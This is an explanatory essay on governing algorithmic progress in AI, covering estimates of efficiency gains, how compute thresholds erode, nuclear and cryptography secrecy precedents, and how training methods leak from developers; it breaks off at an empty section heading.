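# Governing Algorithmic Progress in AI and Verifying Secret Improvements

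## What algorithmic progress is and why it is hard to govern

Developers train a modern AI system by having a program with billions of adjustable numbers process a very large body of examples, and changing the numbers until the program performs well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three inputs that drive progress in the most capable systems: compute, data and algorithms. Compute is processing power. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform, while the speed of the hardware is measured in FLOP per second. Data is the text, images and artificially generated material from which a system learns. Algorithms are the design of the model and the procedures for training it.

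Algorithmic progress is an improvement in methods that lowers the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability. Suppose that a developer needed 10²⁵ FLOP last year to train a model that passes a certain examination, and that a new method now achieves the same result with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The method has made training five times as efficient. The developer can save the difference, or keep the old budget and obtain a better model. Researchers express this through the notion of effective compute:

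effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of the algorithms

If a new training method is five times as efficient as the old one, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with it is worth as much as a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old one. Compute adjusted in this way is called effective compute. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) use it in *GATE*, an economic model of AI automation, but call it a simplification that neglects many features of algorithmic progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it for a rough estimate, multiplying yearly gains of 1.5 times in compute per dollar, 2.5 times in spending on hardware and 3 times in algorithmic efficiency to get growth in effective compute of about tenfold a year. On these figures, algorithmic efficiency contributes more than either of the other two factors.

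### What an improvement looks like

An algorithmic insight is any technique or design know-how that materially improves AI systems, whether it is in code, in documents or in people's heads. Some insights concern a model's architecture, or internal design. Around 2017 the field began to move from LSTM networks, which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary, to the Transformer, which relates all the words of a passage to one another at once. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of both kinds. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformers to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the difference was roughly 350-fold.

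Other insights concern how models are trained. A developer with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more training data. An influential 2020 analysis favoured larger models. A 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla scaling after the model that demonstrated it, showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this change gave a 3.7-fold gain for 2023 budgets.

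Post-training comes after the main run (pre-training), in which the model learns to predict text. Developers now use it to teach "reasoning" models to work through a problem at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this improved the first such models by the same amount as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but made them substantially more expensive to run. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can also save a great deal of training compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute.

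Most improvements are much smaller than these. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that every frontier AI company regularly finds gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold (quoted in Josephson 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). Josephson's team tested three common refinements together on a small model and found a gain of about 3.5-fold.

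### How fast methods improve

Researchers have no direct way to measure the efficiency of AI methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the problem to measuring productivity in economics, where technological progress is the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital. AI researchers likewise attribute to algorithms any gain in capability that growth in training compute does not explain. Their estimates therefore depend on which models they include, how they measure capability and what they assume about the value of extra compute.

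The usual starting point is a 2024 study by Ho and other colleagues, which covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to the summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better methods took about 8.4 months to cut in half the pre-training compute that a given level of performance required, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The common figure of "about 3× a year" comes from this result. It is now a historical estimate, because the data end before reasoning models appeared and the study left out post-training.

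A newer estimate is about twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that

C = k · log(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute, k the return on additional compute and b the quality of its methods. To find k, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation the recipe stays the same and only the scale changes, so any difference in capability must come from compute. The average was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, and exp(0.297/0.168) is approximately 6. The weak point is k. Llama 2 alone implies 4× a year and Llama 3.1 alone implies 20×, and the full range runs from 1× (no progress at all) to 50×.

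The highest of the well-known estimates comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that advocates halting the development of superintelligent AI. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher estimated how quickly the least training compute used to reach each of several score levels on a composite test fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was 16× a year, and an average using weights he chose himself was about 60×. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct seven and a half months later with about a tenth of the training compute. However, the newer model reasons at length before answering and costs more to run, which offsets some of the saving in training.

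Scher's fuller account of the method shows how unstable such numbers are. Estimates at individual score levels ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year. A commenter on the post objected that the result was driven by two models known for using a lot of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the commenter withdrew that objection. The commenter's other objections are stronger. Developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, and test questions leak into training data over time, both of which would make progress look faster than it is. Scher's overall estimate is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

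Part of the disagreement disappears once catch-up progress is separated from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to reach a capability falls after some developer has first reached it. Frontier progress is how much more capable the best systems would become through better methods alone, if training compute stayed the same. Scher measured catch-up progress, which can be faster because followers know that the goal is attainable and can train on the outputs of the models they are chasing. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires guessing what old methods would have achieved at compute levels where nobody tried them.

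Algorithmic progress can look very different at the frontier than at a fixed level of performance. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, training compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The compute behind the top model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while shared improvements in method were worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Yet the minimum compute a major developer needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold, or almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. A government should therefore look mainly at compute if it is worried about who will build the most powerful system, but it has to account for this faster fall in required compute if it is worried about how many actors will soon be able to build last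 year's system.

The benefit of an algorithmic improvement can also depend on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues tested the innovations of the past decade one at a time, most produced little gain. Nearly nine-tenths of the efficiency gains they could account for (on a logarithmic scale) came from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. They estimate that methods improved by about 2.1× a year for developers at the compute frontier, while a developer confined to runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained perhaps 20-fold in total from 2012 to 2023. These results rest on very small experiments and a long extrapolation, but they suggest that no single rate of progress applies to every developer.

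Some of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested model recipes from successive years in combination with public datasets from the same years, in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Between 2019 and 2025, better data improved efficiency 12-fold, while better recipes improved it only 3.7-fold. They warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, and that much of the value of new recipes lay in making large runs possible. But most published rates of algorithmic progress combine the two, so a rule against new algorithms that didn't cover data curation would miss some of the progress those rates measure.

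In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and offers a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. It seems reasonably certain that the compute requirement falls several-fold each year, but the exact rate is uncertain.

### How a compute threshold erodes

The rate of algorithmic progress matters because most proposals to limit AI development do so by limiting compute. A compute cap is a legal limit on the operations an actor may perform or the hardware it may hold. For example, MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* proposes prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

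Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to produce today, which is 100 times the prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the requirement falls by a factor of r every year, it reaches the threshold after log(100)/log(r) years. It takes twice as long to reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins.

| Yearly reduction in required compute | Source of the rate | Years until below 10²⁴ FLOP | Years until below 10²² FLOP |
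|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho's 2024 study, pre-training only | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 16× | MIRI, median, catch-up | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average, catch-up | 1.1 | 2.2 |

At that point, anyone legally allowed to train a 10²⁴ FLOP model can legally produce the capability. The time it takes to reach that point is as uncertain as the rates. Scher's 80% interval alone gives a range of ten months to more than six and a half years.

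The calculation assumes a constant rate of progress, which there are good reasons to doubt. Progress may come in jumps, as it did with the Transformer. Catching up through distillation requires a larger model to learn from, and a prohibition might prevent anyone from building one. A cap might also slow research, since developers need compute to discover and test new methods. AI systems that do the work of AI researchers, however, could speed it up. The table therefore illustrates how a fixed threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve, but does not forecast any date.

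A government can respond by lowering the threshold, but Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* why this only works for a time. Each reduction means supervising more and smaller clusters of chips, which costs more and is more intrusive. Meanwhile, the dangerous capability comes within reach of actors whose clusters are too small for anybody to monitor. In the extreme case, a single consumer graphics card would be enough, and governments could no longer control the capability by regulating compute.

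### Why methods are harder to control than chips

Inspectors can count chips, and Barnett notes that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the existing capacity. Training runs can also be measured in FLOP, which gives lawmakers a simple test. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold in force anywhere. President Trump later revoked the order. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, says in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that such thresholds are relatively easy to understand and measure but are an imperfect proxy for risk, partly because of algorithmic progress.

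A method lacks the physical properties that make a chip easy to regulate, and it takes almost no effort to copy. The Chinchilla correction, for example, can be stated in one sentence (increase model size and training data together), and an engineer who hears it can apply it with existing hardware.

Algorithmic progress is also easy to conceal. Mertens and colleagues estimate that some developers use compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others, and that the efficiency of two models from the same company can differ by a factor of more than 40. Outsiders can calculate such gaps only after a model's release, and only if they know its training compute. The calculation doesn't show which technique was responsible, or whether the gap came from a better algorithm or better data. If a developer kept its best model for internal use, outsiders would have no score to analyse.

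Keeping an algorithmic improvement secret does not stop other developers from discovering it independently. If Amodei is right that every frontier company regularly finds its own efficiency gains, suppressing one company's result may only delay its spread.

Finally, governments can seize chips or switch them off, but they cannot take back a method once people know it. Barnett grades the ways governments could lose control of AI by how reversible they are, rating lost track of hardware "difficult" to undo and continued algorithmic progress "almost impossible". This is a reason to act early, when it is also hard to know what to restrict. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique that brought little visible benefit in the small models of 2019 but became important as models grew. A regulator who examined it in 2019 would have had little reason to object.

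### Four things a rule could target

"Restricting algorithmic progress" can refer to several rules, which differ in what it takes to verify them. Verification is how one party gains justified confidence that another is keeping agreed rules.

A rule can forbid the discovery of new methods by prohibiting "restricted research", meaning research that would advance AI capabilities or weaken verification. The great advantage of such a ban is that it acts before there is anything to copy. But the forbidden work consists of thinking, writing code and running experiments that may be small, and it closely resembles permitted work. Barnett suggests that governments could keep track of researchers and interview them regularly. The pool of people able to advance the frontier is still fairly small, so their disappearance into a secret programme might attract notice. However, states may refuse inspectors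 access to classified research, and monitoring human researchers would become much less useful once AI systems could do the research.

A rule against publishing algorithmic improvements leaves the discoverer free to keep working and to profit from the result. It is comparatively easy to enforce against anyone who publishes openly, because the violation happens at an identifiable moment, when a paper or piece of code becomes public. Its main effect would be to slow others from catching up. It does not prevent independent discovery, and it deprives outsiders, including governments, of one of their few ways to learn about the state of the art.

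Possession is a stranger thing to regulate, because an authority can order a company to lock up or delete the code and documents that describe a method, and can search for copies, but cannot order engineers to forget it. In practice, a rule on possession would have to govern who may have access to the material, how they must protect it, and what people who know the method may do when they change employers.

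The remaining option is to regulate use, by limiting the large training runs that turn a method into a powerful system. Inspectors can enforce such limits without knowing the method, as long as they can locate the chips and establish how many operations they perform and for what purpose, which is why most existing proposals start here. But algorithmic progress erodes this kind of rule. For this reason, MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* combines limits on the scale of training with restrictions on certain research, and Barnett argues that governments would probably need to restrict some research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. Although use is the easiest of these activities to observe, a lasting limit on it would therefore depend on a ban on discovery, which is among the hardest to verify.

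## Nuclear fission and cryptography: earlier attempts to restrict publishable research

Nuclear physicists in 1939 and cryptographers in the 1970s worked on ideas that a competent colleague could use after reading a few pages, and that could help a hostile government as easily as a friendly one. In both fields, some of the people involved tried to keep such ideas out of print through personal appeals, journal editors, criminal law, patent orders and export licences, with very uneven results.

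### Szilard's appeal and the French refusal

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin found that neutrons, uncharged particles from the atomic nucleus, could split uranium. If each split, or fission, released several more neutrons, these could split other nuclei in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, had worried about such a reaction since 1933. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart used letters, telegrams and interviews to reconstruct how Szilard tried to keep the research secret.

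Szilard's early efforts in Britain had gone badly. He patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

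On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group. As he recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, he suggested that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately, and publish nothing if fission turned out to release neutrons. He promised to cable if his American colleagues agreed on any steps. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his fission experiments but not secrecy. Joliot received no cable in the following weeks, and in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

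The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he gave way to the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. Szilard and his friends then worked out a scheme in which physicists would still send papers to journals, so that the date of receipt showed who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Szilard argued that anyone who held out would eventually have to join, because members could read his results while withholding their own from him. Prominent British physicists, a rival group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review* agreed to the scheme.

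Joliot refused in early April. He had little sympathy with secrecy in principle, and his group doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might lose the funding they needed to develop nuclear power. They also didn't believe that manuscripts passing between four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had announced the same discovery, so the discovery no longer seemed secret. Weart suggests that the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Niels Bohr had written to them about it.

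On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which then started official research programmes. One capable group outside the pact was enough to end it. The pact had no monitoring, and its only penalty was exclusion from the shared manuscripts.

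### The review committee of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States continued. When Szilard asked the government's uranium committee for help in April 1940, the only response came from an admiral attending as an observer, who suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

Szilard had withheld his own paper on reactor design, and he next asked Fermi not to publish a measurement Fermi had made with his student Herbert Anderson. It showed that carbon could slow neutrons down without absorbing them, as the kind of reactor they planned required. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept the figure secret after George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, asked him to. German scientists later measured the same quantity wrongly, gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water,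 which they never obtained in sufficient amounts. Weart thinks that publishing this one number might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Louis Turner of Princeton also agreed to hold back a paper. He had predicted that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. But in June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley published the first step of the process Turner had described, because they had not seen its connection with fission. Szilard's approach could not prevent this, since it relied on authors to recognise when their results were dangerous.

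Their paper drew protests from as far away as Britain and strengthened the case for a more formal system, which Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had just obtained through the National Research Council, a body of scientists outside the government. Journal editors sent doubtful manuscripts to Breit, who mailed them to a small subcommittee and then told the editors which to print. Sensitive papers went only to a limited number of researchers. Authors kept their claim to priority because the papers would eventually appear with their original dates. Henry Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of the American bomb project, called the arrangement very successful and stressed that it was entirely voluntary.

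Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor, whose refusal to print a paper was enough to enforce the restrictions, so Breit's committee did not have to monitor laboratories. The fall of France had also made physicists more willing to accept restrictions. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. The voluntary system was not needed for long. Smyth reports that war work soon absorbed most American physicists, which reduced the flow of papers to almost nothing. In *Security Classification of Information*, Quist describes the rules that replaced the voluntary system. Chief investigators signed secrecy pledges, and each person received only the information needed for his own task.

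The censorship hid the results but left a gap in the literature that an outsider could notice. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague had discovered that uranium occasionally splits by itself. In early 1942 Flerov, then serving in the air force, searched the foreign journals in a library in Voronezh for reactions to the discovery. He found none, and the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the United States had a secret programme, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Soviet spies had already sent Moscow documents on the British project, so his letter was not the only cause of the Soviet decision. But his inference was correct, and he made it without access to secrets. He could notice the silence because fission had recently been a busy, open field, whereas an AI company that has published little about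 its methods for years would leave no comparable gap.

### Secret from the moment of creation

After the war, American officials considered two ways to control the bomb. A State Department plan of 1946 would have put uranium and dangerous facilities under international control. *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the nuclear secrecy history blog Restricted Data, explains that the plan dealt with physical materials and explicitly did not rely on secrecy. Congress meanwhile chose secrecy for domestic law. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the Atomic Energy Act left basic science free and restricted only "related technical information". According to Quist, the drafters found it hard to separate the two. News of Soviet espionage strengthened the case for strict control, and the Act that became law in August 1946 covered nearly all information about atomic energy.

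The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which included all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons and on the production of fissionable material. Quist points out two unusual features. First, information that fits the definition is secret as soon as someone thinks of it, without any decision by an official, which is why lawyers call it "born classified" or "born secret". The government can only decide whether to release information from the category. Second, the rule applies even if the government never owned or controlled the information, so a private citizen's own work can be a state secret.

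In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* tested this rule. It had commissioned an article on how the hydrogen bomb works from Howard Morland, a freelance writer. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* notes that Morland had no security clearance and no access to Restricted Data. The editors sent the draft to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. When the magazine declined, the government sued to stop publication. In *'Born Classified'*, the lawyer James Goodale (1979) pointed out that, on the government's theory, it had to prove only that the content met the definition of Restricted Data and that the publisher had the state of mind the Act requires. It did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it.

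In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban until trial, against a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. He conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb requires a large and sophisticated industry. But he found that it contained vital concepts not available to the public, and that it could help a medium-sized country build a bomb faster by steering it away from approaches that don't work. To show how long a simple oversight can last, he cited French physicists of the late 1930s, who had not fully accounted for how neutrons multiply in a chain reaction. Other physicists took about a year to notice the error. He justified the ban by the "disparity of risk", since a mistaken ban could be corrected later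 but a nuclear war could not.

The ban lasted about six months. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, which contained much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court decided whether the Constitution allows the government to claim ideas that private people have worked out for themselves. Neither the Act's prison terms nor the court's order prevented another determined amateur from reaching similar conclusions. The lawsuit may even have helped such people, because it revealed that Morland was close to the truth. The rule probably worked better inside the weapons laboratories, where the government employed the experts and could withdraw their clearances.

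### Patent orders and research grants

The National Security Agency (NSA) deciphers foreign communications and protects American ones. Until the 1970s it had little academic competition in cryptography, the science of codes and ciphers. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a key that the recipient has published, but only the recipient holds the separate key that decrypts it. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) explains that the government feared open research would give foreign states ciphers that the NSA could not easily break, alert them to weaknesses in their own codes, and expose American codes.

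In 1977 the IEEE, an engineers' association, received a letter warning that papers at its next symposium might violate the law on arms exports. The writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only his home address but turned out to be an NSA employee. The agency's director later said that Meyer had acted on his own. The IEEE held the symposium anyway. Professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing, and the government took no action.

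The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the agency a stronger legal basis, because it lets a defence agency have the Patent Office forbid an applicant to disclose an invention. The House Committee on Government Operations, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), found almost no checks on this power. An order required only the defence agency's opinion that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security". The Patent Office could not overrule that opinion, and no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate. For twenty years after 1958, the number of orders stayed between 4,100 and 5,100. Inventors had a right to compensation, but since 1945 they had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department, roughly one for every thousand orders the military had requested. The department had denied ten of those claims.

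One of the committee's examples was a wartime ship paint. A navy lawyer testified in 1950 that he could hand anyone a barrel of it and defy them to work out how to make it within a reasonable time, whereas the patent application contained "the complete story". AI models are often similar, since outsiders can test a model without learning how its developer trained it. But under the Act, officials learn how an invention is made only because the inventor chooses to apply for a patent. A company that keeps a training method as a trade secret never files the application that would trigger an order.

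The University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee had applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. In April 1978, the Patent Office invoked the Act and threatened Davida with a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. A group in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. The inventors protested, the press took up both cases, and the government withdrew the orders within the year. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error. The material had already appeared in the open literature, and middle managers had made the decision without any internal procedure for challenging it.

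Research grants offered another means of control. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, had agreed in 1977 to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment. In August 1980 an NSF official told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the best-known public-key system, that the foundation would not fund parts of his proposal. Inman telephoned the next day and said that the NSA wanted to fund the work instead. Adleman declined because he feared that the agency might classify his results and cut off his funding if he objected. The NSF gave him the grant in December, on condition that he report any results that might need classification and delay publishing them for up to sixty days while officials reviewed them. When Ronald Rivest of MIT applied for a grant, the university objected that this clause was unnecessary, because it already sent its cryptography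 papers to the NSA at the same time as to other experts. It negotiated different wording.

### Voluntary review and the Bernstein case

The dispute led to a compromise. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because they could not assess how much secrecy the NSA needed (none had sought clearance for the purpose) and partly because researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system. In 1981 they recommended that the NSA invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director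 and three by the President's science adviser, but remained free to ignore the result.

Davida, a member of the group, wrote a dissent arguing that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge with direct applications, and that a voluntary system could be the first step towards a compulsory one. The system did not become compulsory in its first year or so. By 1982, Wallerstein reports, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it settled with the authors. The scheme carried no sanctions, and the agency saw only what authors chose to send. It worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Researchers cooperated, but they had to do very little, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how they would have responded to frequent or burdensome objections.

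The government could also restrict cryptography research through export law, which treated encryption as a munition. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how officials extended that law to technical data. They could restrict even a talk at an open conference in the United States, on the theory that foreigners in the audience might take the information home.

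Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged this system. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption method he had devised, including its source code, the human-readable text of a program. Officials told him he needed an arms export licence, and exporting without one could mean up to ten years in prison. Bernstein sued in 1995, and the district court held the next year that source code is speech under the First Amendment. In 1999 two of three appeals judges agreed that the licensing rules violated the Constitution, because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and provided no prompt court review. The judges withdrew the opinion pending a rehearing by a larger panel. But in January 2000 the government relaxed its rules so that people could post encryption source code online after notifying it, and the case ended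 in 2003 without a binding appeal decision.

Bernstein therefore won most of what he wanted in practice, but not a lasting precedent. An American law requiring a licence to publish AI training code would face the same objection. It might survive if it defined the dangerous material narrowly and guaranteed quick decisions and access to a judge, which the encryption rules did not.

### How long secrets lasted

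Two discoveries in cryptography allow a direct measurement, because people inside secret organisations made them first and outsiders later found them independently.

Public-key cryptography was discovered in secret before it was published. James Ellis, who worked at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that it was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a second soon afterwards. Outside researchers then reached the same results without any leak from GCHQ. Diffie and Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and in 1977 Rivest, Adleman and Adi Shamir described a system that was essentially Cocks's. GCHQ's lead was about six years for the idea and less than four for the method. The agency kept its work secret until 1997, but for the last two decades the secrecy protected only the fact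 that GCHQ had been first.

Differential cryptanalysis stayed hidden much longer, for about sixteen years. The attacker feeds a cipher pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the differences show up in the output, which can reveal the key. IBM's researchers knew the technique by 1974, when they were designing what became the Data Encryption Standard, the US government's cipher for unclassified data. They chose the cipher's internal tables to resist it. The NSA also knew of the technique, and IBM agreed not to explain its choices. Eli Biham and Shamir published the attack in 1990, and Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed the earlier discovery in 1994. In the meantime, outsiders suspected that the unexplained tables hid a weakness. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence examined allegations about the NSA's role and concluded in *Involvement of NSA in the Development of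 the Data Encryption Standard* that the agency had not tampered with the design.

The difference between four years and sixteen probably depends partly on how many people were looking. Computer networks created an obvious need for public-key methods, while few academics in the 1970s studied how to break ciphers of this type. But two examples can't establish how long such secrets typically last, and the sample excludes any technique that no outsider has rediscovered.

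The value of a few years of secrecy also depends on the field. Wallerstein notes that the NSA was designing codes for use until 2030, and that some of its equipment dated from shortly after the Second World War. For the agency, keeping a secret for only four years was close to a failure. AI methods improve so quickly that a four-year lead would be enormous, though it would be hard to keep because rival developers would be searching for the same improvements.

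### Where AI differs

Scarce materials could limit the spread of nuclear weapons even when secrecy failed. A country that learned Morland's secret would still have needed a bomb programme, with plutonium or enriched uranium and the supporting industry. Cryptography had no such barrier, since anyone with an ordinary computer could run the new ciphers. AI methods fall between the two, because turning a method into a frontier system still takes a great many chips, but testing it may take few. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) calls chips and data centres the only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and therefore expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes. Unlike a bomb's need for plutonium or enriched uranium, the need for chips also shrinks every year as algorithms improve.

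The earlier communities were also tiny. In early 1939, only two groups in the world were carrying out the experiment that detected neutrons from fission. In 1982, Wallerstein counted a few dozen cryptographers, most of whom worked together, and fewer than 100 papers a year. He warned that the voluntary model might not transfer to other fields, which were larger and had no agency as competent as the NSA to judge the papers. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI. Many of them can post a paper or a program online without an editor, so nobody has the position that the *Physical Review*'s editor held in 1940. Pre-publication review of AI research would also miss improvements that companies use but never try to publish.

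Commercial value gives developers mixed incentives. Even in 1939, the hope of nuclear power made the French reluctant to fall behind. In cryptography, a 1981 study for NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, predicted that strong encryption would become almost free to build into hardware within five to ten years and that conflict between civilian and security needs would grow. By the 1990s, software companies were among the strongest opponents of export controls. An AI company already has reason to hide its best methods from competitors, so a ban on publishing them may cost it little, but a ban on using them would cost it a great deal. The few compensation claims under the Invention Secrecy Act are no guide to what such a company might demand.

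The earlier restrictions also differed from an AI research ban in their purpose, which was to control who could learn of a discovery. Szilard wanted to keep fission research from Germany and speed up the work in America. Physicists who gave up publication in 1940 could continue their research and expect credit later. Congress let the government's own laboratories use Restricted Data to build better bombs, and the NSA and GCHQ continued to study the methods they hid. A ban on restricted AI research would require the people and governments best placed to make a discovery to forgo it themselves, which nobody in these cases agreed to do.

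## How training methods leak, and what it would take to keep them secret

A developer that discovers a better training method has a commercial reason to hide it from rivals, even if no law requires secrecy. A government that fears the method's spread may want to help keep it secret. The fullest study of how such methods leak is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. It catalogues the ways outsiders could obtain a developer's methods and describes the protection needed against each class of attacker. It takes no position on which methods developers should protect.

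### Why a method is harder to protect than a model

The study extends an earlier RAND framework for protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A developer can keep its weights on a few well-guarded servers and forbid copies on laptops, but a training method is spread across code, design documents, chat messages, slides and the memories of everyone who worked on it.

A thief can run stolen model weights at once. Using a stolen method requires the chips, data and engineers to train a model, but the thief can then use the method in every later model too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had obtained this technique before its publication could have made each later generation of their own models far more usable. A group too small to use a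 stolen method could still sell it to a larger one.

The RAND team sorts insights by the stage at which developers apply them. Training-time insights include architectures such as the Transformer, scaling laws, and new ways of cleaning or selecting data. Post-training insights are usually cheap to apply. Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper to run or improve its answers. One example is "scaffolding", software that lets the model work through a task in steps and use tools. A small team could use post-training and inference insights to strengthen a publicly available model without training one from scratch, so a limit on large training runs would miss some of their effects. The definition of an insight excludes model weights, raw datasets and knowledge already public.

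How hard an insight is to protect depends partly on its size. One person can memorise a trick that takes a few sentences to explain, but would struggle to steal a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code. An insight is also harder to protect when more engineers need it for their jobs, because any of them might reveal it. Whether it is held in a document, a program or somebody's memory determines which kinds of theft are possible. Finally, insights differ in observability, meaning how much outsiders can infer from the finished product. For example, anyone who uses a reasoning model can see that it reasons, while some training tricks leave no visible trace.

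A thief also gains more from an insight that transfers easily to other models and kinds of hardware. The advantage lasts until something better replaces the insight or somebody else discovers it, which for some insights takes only a few weeks.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. Workshop participants thought that even an idea as important as the Transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

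### What the experts thought attackers could do

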